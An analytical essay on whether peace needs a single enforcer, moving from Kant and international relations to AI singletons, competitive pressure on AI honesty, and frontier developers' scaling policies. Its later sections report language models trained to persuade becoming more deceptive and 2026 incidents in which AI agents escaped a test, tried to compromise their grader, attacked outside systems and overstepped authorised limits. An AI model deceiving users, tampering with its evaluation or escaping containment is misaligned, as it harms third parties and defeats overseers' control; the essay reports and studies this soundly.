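Immanuel Kant hoped for a peace that needed no dominant power. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed that every state should become a republic, that these republics should form a federation, and that foreigners should have a right to visit other countries peacefully, which would allow trade to grow. He argued that citizens will hesitate to start a war they would have to fight and pay for, whereas a king can start one without giving up his banquets and palaces. Trade gives people another reason to avoid war, because fighting interrupts it.

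Kant wanted the federation to rely on its members' voluntary restraint and to have no power over them, although each republic would still enforce laws at home. He thought that reason favoured a world republic but that states would refuse to join one. He also feared that a single world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal tested a modern version of this programme using data on pairs of states from the 1880s to 1992. Pairs had fewer military disputes if both were democratic, if they traded a lot relative to the size of their economies, or if they belonged to many of the same international organisations. Each pattern remained after they adjusted for distance, alliances and relative strength. Reiter considers these three influences a powerful restraint on war, and thinks trade has helped reduce conflict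 between Israel and Jordan and between China and Taiwan.

The influence of democracy is the most disputed part. Braumoeller accepts that the evidence for peace between democracies is strong, but notes that much of it comes from after 1945, when most democracies were on the same side of the Cold War. Before the First World War, democracies were few and often far apart. He also cites a 2015 study by Skyler Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha, which found that democracy, trade and shared institutions together reduce conflict, but that democracy matters least of the three.

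The direction of causation is also uncertain, because countries with peaceful borders may find it easier to become democratic. The political scientist Christopher Layne looked at crises in which democracies nearly fought. In 1898 British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan, and France backed down. Layne thought France did so because Britain was stronger, not because the two countries shared democratic values. Fashoda would count as a success for democratic peace in a statistical study, but the peace was at best conditional. George complains that much of the research fails to distinguish conditional peace from stable peace.

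Democracy is not necessary for a long peace either. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Europe's great powers agreed to consult one another and to prevent revolutions, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. Most of them were monarchies that wanted to suppress democratic ideas. They avoided war with one another until the Crimean War of the 1850s, partly through conferences and partly by sending armies to crush revolts in smaller states. Trade did not keep Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914, although they were major trading partners.

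### Making conquest illegal

In 1928 the leading powers signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as a way to settle disputes. It set no penalties for violations. Japan, Italy and Germany all signed it, and within about a decade they were conquering their neighbours. Historians have often ridiculed the pact.

The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defended the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war, in *The Internationalists* (2017). Before 1928, they argue, international law let a state go to war over a grievance and keep the territory it won. Afterwards, other states increasingly refused to recognise conquests, so a conqueror could hold land but had trouble becoming its legal owner. They count about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years after 1948.

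However, the pact existed for two decades before this improvement. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors of the Second World War returned most of the territory that other states had seized since 1928. But that means armies enforced the rule. Nuclear weapons and American predominance also emerged around the time of the improvement and could explain much of it. Still, a rule may help enforcers decide which side to oppose, even if it can't replace them.

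Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in August 1990 shows how enforcement can work. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo within four days. When Iraq had not withdrawn by mid-January, a coalition of more than 30 countries attacked and freed Kuwait by the end of February. The Security Council authorised the war but had no army of its own, so member states carried out the punishment themselves. They avoided the problem of who pays to punish by dividing the burden. The United States supplied most of the troops, while other countries, mainly Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Germany, paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the war cost the United States.

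Unlike Iraq, Russia had nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It vetoed a resolution against the invasion, and Ukraine's supporters imposed sanctions and sent weapons but did not send troops to fight. Stronger states can evidently enforce the ban on conquest against a middling power if they want to, but enforcing it against one of the strongest is much harder.

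### Neighbours who stopped preparing for war

Some neighbouring states do not seem to need enforcement to stay at peace. In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called such groups of states security communities. George quotes their description of such a community as offering "real assurance" that its members will settle disputes without fighting. Deutsch's group studied the history of the North Atlantic region and concluded that these communities were easier to achieve and keep when governments stayed separate than when they merged. For example, a common government did not prevent the American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

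| Neighbours | Last war with each other | Later signs of possible war | Protector while their peace became stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Sweden | 1814 | Both mobilised troops in 1905 | None over both |
| The United States and Canada | 1812–1815, when Canada was British | War plans until the 1930s | Britain, for Canada only |
| France and Germany | 1939–1945 | None comparable after 1945 | The United States |

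France and West Germany best support the case for coercion. They made peace after the Allies had defeated, occupied and disarmed Germany, and American troops then stayed to guard Western Europe against the Soviet Union. In 1951 the two countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries, the basis of any war effort, under a shared authority. This made secret rearmament harder and gave both countries something to lose. But the victory in 1945 was not enough by itself. Victory in 1918 had produced only two decades of peace, and George credits Jean Monnet and others with deliberate efforts to reconcile the two countries after 1945.

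France and Germany remain at peace today for different reasons than those that began the peace. France has nuclear weapons and Germany has none, yet German governments do not plan for a French attack. The European Union does impose penalties. In 2005 its highest court ordered France to pay a €20 million fine, plus €57.8 million for every further six months of delay, for failing to enforce rules against landing undersized fish. But the court has no police to collect the money, and France pays because it values its membership. It is uncertain whether the peace would survive if American troops left Europe, although fear of the United States does not seem to be what keeps the two countries from fighting each other.

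In North America, the likely aggressor was also the strongest power, so nobody could have policed the relationship. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes to a few small vessels, and either could withdraw with six months' notice. This was conditional restraint, but both sides kept building forts and had several more war scares. George cites Stephen Rock's research on how Britain resolved the main disputes late in the century by appeasing the United States. Britain had growing rivals elsewhere and needed to avoid making another enemy.

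In *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan argues that different processes matter as states move from rivalry through hesitant cooperation to friendship. In his account, one side first makes a concession, the other responds with restraint, and wider contact later changes how the two societies see each other. He thinks that stable peace, once it exists, depends on this goodwill and not on deterrence. The change was slow in North America. In the 1930s the US Army still had a plan for a war with Britain that included invading Canada, so by George's test the peace was not yet fully stable after more than a century without war.

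Norway and Sweden come closest to a stable peace without an enforcer. Sweden took Norway from Denmark in 1814 and fought a short war to make the Norwegians accept a union. When Norway's parliament declared the union over in June 1905, both countries mobilised troops, but they negotiated a separation that September. Norway agreed to dismantle most of its new border forts, and both countries accepted a neutral zone along the frontier and promised to take many future disputes to arbitration. They negotiated under the threat of war, so this was still a conditional peace. It later became stable without a common protector. Norway joined NATO in 1949 and Sweden stayed out until 2024, and in those 75 years neither had reason to fear the other.

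Three pairs of neighbours are too few to show what stable peace requires. All three had earlier fought or faced the threat of war, but so have most neighbours, including many who still fight. A past settlement by force therefore doesn't explain much on its own. Evidently, stable peace doesn't always need a shared protector either.

Stable peace can also weaken. In January 2025 Trump said he would use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States, and refused to rule out military force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. George's definition of stable peace allows the economic threat but not the refusal to rule out military force. Trump said a year later that he would not use force over Greenland. By then, Denmark's military intelligence service had written in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out using force even against allies.

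## In the long run, must there be a single enforcer?

Norway and Sweden keep the peace without a protector, and farmers in Valencia have shared their canals for centuries under officials they elect. Alexander did not deny that such arrangements can work, but he argued that they will not last because technology will remove the conditions that allow them. He argued that only a single power over everything can then protect what people value.

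### Four brakes and a Gardener

If competition rewards anyone who gives up something valuable for an advantage, it should have reduced life to bare survival long ago. Alexander named four things that have held it back.

| What holds competition back | Alexander's example | What technology could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | A dead whale sinks to the sea floor, and its finders briefly have more food than they can eat | Let minds copy themselves until they have used up any surplus |
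| Physical limits | A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them | Provide machines that never eat or sleep |
| Competition that serves people | A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers | Replace the workers, so that their wishes stop mattering |
| Coordination | Governments, guilds and friends punish people who break rules | Help people to organise, but also help them to escape any authority |

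Human populations grow slowly, so a surplus can last for generations. Software that doubled in number every year would use up a millionfold surplus in 20 years.

A country could try to protect its way of life by banning dangerous technologies at home. Alexander thought this would fail because other countries would not ban them. A country that banned them would have to copy its rivals, lose to them, or spend more and more on its defences. He concluded that the "Gardener" must rule everything, rather than only a walled garden.

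He expected the Gardener to be a superintelligent AI. An AI that could design better AIs might improve so quickly that it left every rival behind and could suppress competition permanently. If it shared human values, those values would be safe. If nobody built such a Gardener, he expected the future to go either to an AI with some pointless goal or to copied minds that had edited out everything except the drive to compete.

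One of Alexander's examples shows a weakness in the argument. Members of Quiverfull, a Christian movement, try to have as many children as possible. They calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half within three generations. But by their own account, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, the movement would shrink to under 1% in the same time. Selection favours a set of values only if the winners pass those values on, and people often don't. Software that copies itself exactly would not have this problem, so Alexander's fear is better founded for AI than for religious movements.

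Alexander said less about why the fourth brake, coordination, should fail. He acknowledged that technology can help people coordinate, but he thought coordination works only when those who coordinate hold most of the power, and a superintelligence would hold more than everyone else combined. That is true of one superintelligence far ahead of the rest. If several of similar strength emerged together, none would hold most of the power, and they might make agreements. Alexander wrote that people would be "super-doomed" in that case, but he gave no separate argument that the AIs could not cooperate.

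### Singletons and black balls

Alexander drew much of this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one highest decision-maker. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and a set of shared norms with effective means of enforcing them. So a singleton doesn't have to be a single ruler. If the fish farmers reliably punished every polluter themselves, and nobody could break up their arrangement, they would be something like a singleton on the lake.

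In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave another reason to want a single enforcer. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this in advance. Suppose instead that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

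Fines and prison sentences would not deter someone who was willing to die, so the authorities would have to prevent every attack. Bostrom imagined a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software and human officers watch for signs of bomb-making. Every country would need such a system, because bombers could work from any country that refused.

He also described other black balls, such as a weapon that gives a great advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a technology that tempts millions of people to each do a little harm, as on the lake. He thought the world would need strong global governance to deal with these, more than close surveillance of individuals.

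Bostrom did not claim that there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that discovers it, or that a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" surveillance device would be better on balance. His argument also allows for enforcement without a single police force, since each government could watch its own territory and let the others inspect its work. But the others would have to force any government that refused to comply, and a nuclear power's refusal would be as hard to overcome as Russia's invasion of Ukraine has been.

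### Can good values keep up?

Alexander's argument assumes that competition gradually eliminates anything that doesn't help to win. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this assumption in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He expects human workers to lose to advanced AI at almost everything, but he distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. Parents can hire a guard to protect children who could never win a fight. Similarly, AIs might earn money and fight wars on behalf of people who could no longer do either.

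For this to work, the AIs would have to pursue the values that people gave them. Building an AI that promotes human welfare may take more time and money than building one that maximises clicks. Researchers call this difference an alignment tax. Carlsmith asked what problems would remain if researchers reduced the tax to zero.

Some conflicts, such as arms races, leave all sides worse off. These are multipolar traps in the ordinary sense, because every party would welcome a way out. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about them, since better technology should make agreements easier to reach and keep.

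He is more worried that some values might win because holding them gives a competitive advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a reason to doubt this, the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with happy people. Both need resources first, so the second AI can copy everything the first does to get them and behave differently only when it uses them. If the assumption holds, having good values doesn't put an AI at a disadvantage in competing for resources.

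The assumption fails if winning requires destroying what one side wants. Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn everything in a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would be reluctant to do the same. A treaty would not help either, because the locust doesn't see the waste as a loss.

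So the locust is like a sweatshop owner who likes paying low wages, not one caught in a multipolar trap. The others can only defend themselves or stop it by force. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not separate this problem clearly enough from multipolar traps. In a trap, an enforcer gives all the parties something they want, as the king does for the fish farmers, but against locusts it imposes one side's values on the other.

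Less exotic values could also be a handicap. One side might refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to consider whether its plans would cause suffering.

How much a handicap matters depends on whether the winners can take what the losers have. Suppose two societies start out equally rich, but one grows by 5% a year while the other spends more on art and so grows by 4.5%. After 500 years the second society has about 8% of their combined wealth, and after 1,000 years less than 1%, but it is far richer than when it started. It has lost only if the first society can conquer it or claim resources that both need. On a single planet, growth would run into limits long before then, so the art-loving society would need borders it could defend.

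A commenter on Carlsmith's talk applied this to space and put the chance that defence has the advantage there at about 80%, because distant resources are hard to attack. On that guess, doing nothing about locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Little evidence supports the figure, but the argument connects the case for a Gardener to the question Jervis asked about fortresses. If defence is easy enough, many different societies can survive side by side without a single enforcer.

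Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and consciousness might come with intelligence. Even so, he thinks the best futures probably require people to restrict some competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values. Enforcing such a ban would require much less power than running the universe, but the enforcer would still have to reach everywhere that somebody could build a locust. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him.

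### Models trained to win

Although no locusts exist yet, researchers can already test how training an AI to win affects its honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. The writing model then learned from the majority's choice. In a second form of training, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

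Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. These are the results of the second form of training:

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
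| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the messages more misleading in five of the six cases. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. One post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

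The abstract reports that Qwen produced 188.6% more disinformation on social media alongside 7.5% more engagement. The disinformation rate rose by about three percentage points from a low base. Among Qwen's sales pitches, about four more in 1,024 were misleading. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different forms of training.

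Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms were less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not rise on average.

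The experiment is also weak evidence about competition itself. The audience was choosing between two drafts by the same model, and a monopolist who trained a model to be persuasive could have got the same result. It is better evidence about Alexander's third brake, because it shows that a message can please an audience without serving it. Nobody in the simulation could check a claim or punish a false one. El and Zou suggest that real users might do both, which could reduce the harm.

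*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested ten models under pressure without retraining them. When the instructions made economic survival depend on success, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The most advanced models also mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning.

Penalties can reduce this kind of deception, at least inside one market. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace where language models wrote the product listings. The models were told to be honest, but under competitive pressure they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added. The platform could not check the claims, so it lowered a seller's rating when complaints rose above the level that honest sellers receive by mistake. This reduced dishonest sellers' sales at no loss to honest sellers.

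The lower ratings alone hardly changed what the models wrote. Yang and colleagues got a large change only when a fall in a seller's rating also triggered a note telling it to reconsider its recent behaviour. Together, the penalty and the note cut the share of invented features by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A model may not respond to a penalty as a selfish farmer would, so an enforcer of AI agents may have to do more than set the right fine.

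The platform is a central enforcer, but it can enforce rules only in its own market. A seller that wanted to lie could move to a platform with weaker rules, and buyers who preferred the more exciting listings there might follow. The walled garden has the same problem, but this case is small enough for an ordinary government to deal with.

### One centre or many?

In October 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and an AI safety researcher known as Plex discussed whether people could stay safe in a world with many powerful AIs. Plex expects such a world to decay unless something at the top can punish defectors, while Tang would build protection from the bottom up.

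They used an example from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent "Minds" run spaceships and look after the humans aboard. Plex thinks this could be stable because the Minds share values and would unite against any that turned cruel. If they were competing for power instead, a Mind that used fewer resources on its passengers would have more to compete with. Over many rounds, the Minds that cared least would gain the most power. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only lead the Minds to find the way of keeping 100,000 humans conscious that used the fewest resources. The other Minds might notice, but there would be no "unified top-level system for punishing defectors".

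Plex thinks a similar erosion is possible even if no AI seizes power. Companies and individuals would hand one decision after another to AI systems because it was convenient and profitable, until people had little influence over anything.

Tang accepted much of this, including that a community which looks after its members but can't punish an aggressor will lose to a rival that puts everything into industry. Tang disagreed about how to build protection against such a rival.

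Tang would start with existing AI. Communities would learn to control the recommendation algorithms that choose what their members see, then use them to make better decisions together. Later, each community would have its own AI steward, which Tang calls a *kami*, the Japanese word for a spirit that often belongs to a particular place. A kami's goals would concern only its own community and would not include expansion. Tang thinks moral questions are much easier to settle within one community than for everyone at once. Communities would settle disagreements with each other one level up, but no single level would stand above them all. Tang credits this principle to Ostrom, who studied irrigation groups that nested small units within larger ones.

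Aggressors would remain a danger, so Tang wants communities to develop technologies that favour defence. Where attack still had the advantage, the larger players would have to hold one another to the same rules. Tang also hopes that limited, steerable AI will be good business, and that investors will come to see unlimited AI as irresponsible, as happened with Freon, a brand of CFC. Public dashboards could track political polarisation and similar measures, and give early warning if AI systems were drifting from what people wanted.

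But Plex thought that the AIs with the fewest limits would make the most money, and that no one had yet held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Developers could also hide how far they had gone more easily than others could find out. A capable AI might learn to keep the metrics looking good while life got worse, and each community might make choices that seemed right locally but harmed the system as a whole.

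Tang replied in part that human communities are already the superintelligence people are looking for, and that an AI should serve them as a coach serves a team. It would be loyal to the relationships between people, not to any one person's wishes. It would help people with different values find arrangements they could all live with, without averaging those values. If such communities found that nobody could safely build a more powerful AI, they would be organised well enough to stop. Plex agreed that this would be a win, but still doubted that an AI clever enough to be a useful kami would stay within its limits.

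Tang's two precedents involve more coercion than the plan suggests. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and Ostrom's irrigation groups all operated inside states.

Plex's argument also has a gap. Plex gives good reasons to think that somebody must punish defectors, but the enforcer need not be a single authority. The Minds could do it together if they noticed a breach in time and could solve the old problem of who bears the burden of punishing. Tang assumes something similar in asking the larger players to police one another. If that worked reliably enough, the result might fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Tang and Plex disagree largely about whether many communities could learn to act together before one AI had become too strong for all of them.

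### Who restrains the enforcer?

Alexander knew that a single ruler could turn out to be a Stalin, but he thought the case for monarchy had been underrated. He argued that a monarch is an "unincentivized incentivizer", who has already won every competition and so is free of the pressures that corrupt everyone else.

Several readers of the essay objected that no monarch has ever been in that position. A king needs generals, officials and tax collectors, and has to keep them loyal while others try to replace him. Even Stalin needed the army and the party elite. Putting one person in charge therefore moves the competition inside the government rather than ending it.

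That reply is convincing for human rulers, but less so for a superintelligent Gardener, which might not need supporters who could desert it. Such a Gardener would be free from Moloch, but also from control by anyone else, because a ruler's need for supporters is one of the last protections that subjects have.

The worst human tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died, the army changed sides or another country won a war. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments also lose confidence when their leaders can see freer countries doing better. A world government would face no foreign armies and have no better-run neighbour to be compared with. Kant expected a world monarchy to become a despotism and then fall apart, but Bostrom's freedom tags might keep one from ever collapsing.

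An enforcer could also do lasting harm while meaning well. If a Gardener in 1700 had permanently protected the values of the most powerful governments of the time, it would have protected slavery.

These dangers have to be weighed against the danger of having no enforcer. Suppose that without one there is a 10% chance of an irreversible catastrophe every century, and that an enforcer would remove that danger but has a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over three centuries, the chance of catastrophe without the enforcer is 27%, slightly less than the chance of tyranny. Over ten centuries, the chance of catastrophe rises to 65%, so the enforcer looks much better.

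But waiting can be the better choice with the same numbers. If another century of work could cut the chance of tyranny from 30% to 15%, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 70% to about 77%, even after allowing for the extra century of danger. All these numbers are made up, but the example shows that someone can believe the world will eventually need an enforcer and still have good reason to reject the first candidate.

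Alexander's conclusion could also worsen the race to build superintelligence. If there will be one Gardener forever, each government and company has a strong reason to make sure the Gardener is its own. Losing to a rival then starts to look as bad as disaster. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, this full enmity raised the risk.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people need protection from both anarchy and a world ruler, and that institutions can provide it by restraining every centre of power at once. He called this arrangement negarchy. His main example was the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up making war on one another but kept their own militias, while the federal government had a small army and divided its powers between branches. As a result, neither the federal government nor any one state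 could easily dominate the rest.

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons make anarchy among states too dangerous, but he also fears what a world state could do with a monopoly on them. He proposes that states bind one another through arms control so thorough that none could launch a sudden attack.

On the lake, a similar design might put a lock on every filter and give the keys to several neighbours, so that no farmer could switch a filter off alone. Unlike a fine, which punishes a breach after it happens, a lock makes the breach difficult. It also gives nobody the power of a king, because each keyholder's own filter is locked too.

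Somebody would still have to respond if a farmer sawed through the lock. In 1860 and 1861 eleven American states tried to leave the union, and it survived only because the federal government raised an enormous army and defeated them. The states had less independence afterwards. Shared control can also be too slow. The keyholders might argue for months about whether a filter was broken, which does little harm on a lake that fills with waste gradually. But a state that secretly built a superintelligence might win before the others agreed that it had broken the rules.

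## Have AI developers kept to their own limits?

When a farmer on the lake promises to keep a filter running, the neighbours can't tell how reliable the promise is until keeping it becomes expensive. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made similar promises since 2023, and some became expensive to keep in 2026. Their response is evidence of how real competitors practise voluntary restraint, though it covers only a few companies and comes largely from their own accounts.

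### A promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The rules had an if-then form. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause if it could not put them in place. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes the company describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

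A footnote gave Anthropic a way out of its commitments, at first only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it. Many people took the commitments to be unconditional.

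The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet its third level of safeguards, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and it switched them on in May 2025. The same month, it narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk because so few employees could manage such a theft.

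### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group, but moved most of the stronger ones, including security able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, into the second. It also dropped its general promise to pause.

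Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's argument is Steve's reasoning about his filter, but it also depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Steve never claimed that the lake would be cleaner if he stayed in business. Every developer can believe that its own presence makes the world safer, and if five companies all think they are the responsible one, none of them will pause.

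Anthropic (2026) also had reasons other than competition. In its announcement, it admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" for anyone. Keeping the old promise might therefore have meant stopping for years. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

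The new policy has an appendix on competitors, which Anthropic kept when it revised the policy again in July. The appendix doesn't cover the case in the last row of this table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
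| One rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race against a careless rival | No delay, only the safeguards it maintains anyway |

Anthropic promises to wait only where it would lose little by waiting or would know that other AI developers were being careful too. The promise doesn't cover the multipolar trap, where Anthropic could lose a lot by waiting and wouldn't know whether the others were being careful.

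Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's starting point has also changed. Under the old rules, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Tit for tat began by cooperating in Axelrod's tournaments, but two players that begin by defecting and then copy each other will defect forever. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new rule and none had a clear lead, each could wait for the others to show that they were safe, and they might never add the extra safeguards.

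Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. It rewrote its rule before reaching the levels where the rule would have been hardest to follow, so it did not have to violate it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the rewrite a broken commitment. Williams and Freund came round to the change because they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than one it would not follow. Both judgements imply that the old promise was weak protection, because a company that can rewrite its own rule faces little more than embarrassment for doing so.

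### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI updated its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level.

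Like Anthropic's old footnote, this clause makes restraint the default and lets OpenAI relax it only after a rival's breach. A release is also easier to observe than the quality of a rival's safety work. But one careless company is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival.

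The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that. But once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may add little to overall risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet just when it matters. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the condition. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

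By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework for a different reason. Its own models had got out of a test.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models working on tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that the first pause lasted two weeks and that the large run restarted on 28 August.

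More pauses followed. In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent reached a public chatbot from inside a training run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites both decisions as examples of how the company is pacing its work.

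Anthropic had accidents too. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. He said no specific incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

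| What the company held back | What set it off | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for the former; until 28 August for the latter | New monitoring that adds about 20% to computing needs |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached a public chatbot | Open-ended from late September | A "competitive cost", with no figure |
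| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its limits in tests | Past its planned October date | Sales from the model |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | No figure |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No single incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Over 100 employees moved to safety and security work |

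The 20% figure comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that runs a filter at this cost spends a fifth more on computing every month for the same result, whereas the cost of a pause ends when the pause does.

There is little sign that any company paused because another had. Anthropic and OpenAI each reacted to their own accidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, relays OpenAI's complaint that it stopped training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. So OpenAI held back without the assurance about its rivals that conditional restraint requires.

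But most of these pauses followed a company's own accident, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may lose customers, and victims may sue, so it has reasons to stop that have nothing to do with its rivals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A developer that fixes a leak in its own laboratory may be like a farmer on the lake with only three farms, who runs a filter purely out of self-interest.

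An agreed limit on pace would require more of companies, since they would have to slow down because the whole industry was progressing too fast, even while their own systems seemed to be under control. Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to that than any earlier pause, and it went beyond what the company's policy clearly required.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day he announced it. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. If investors reward caution, a developer gains less by abandoning it.

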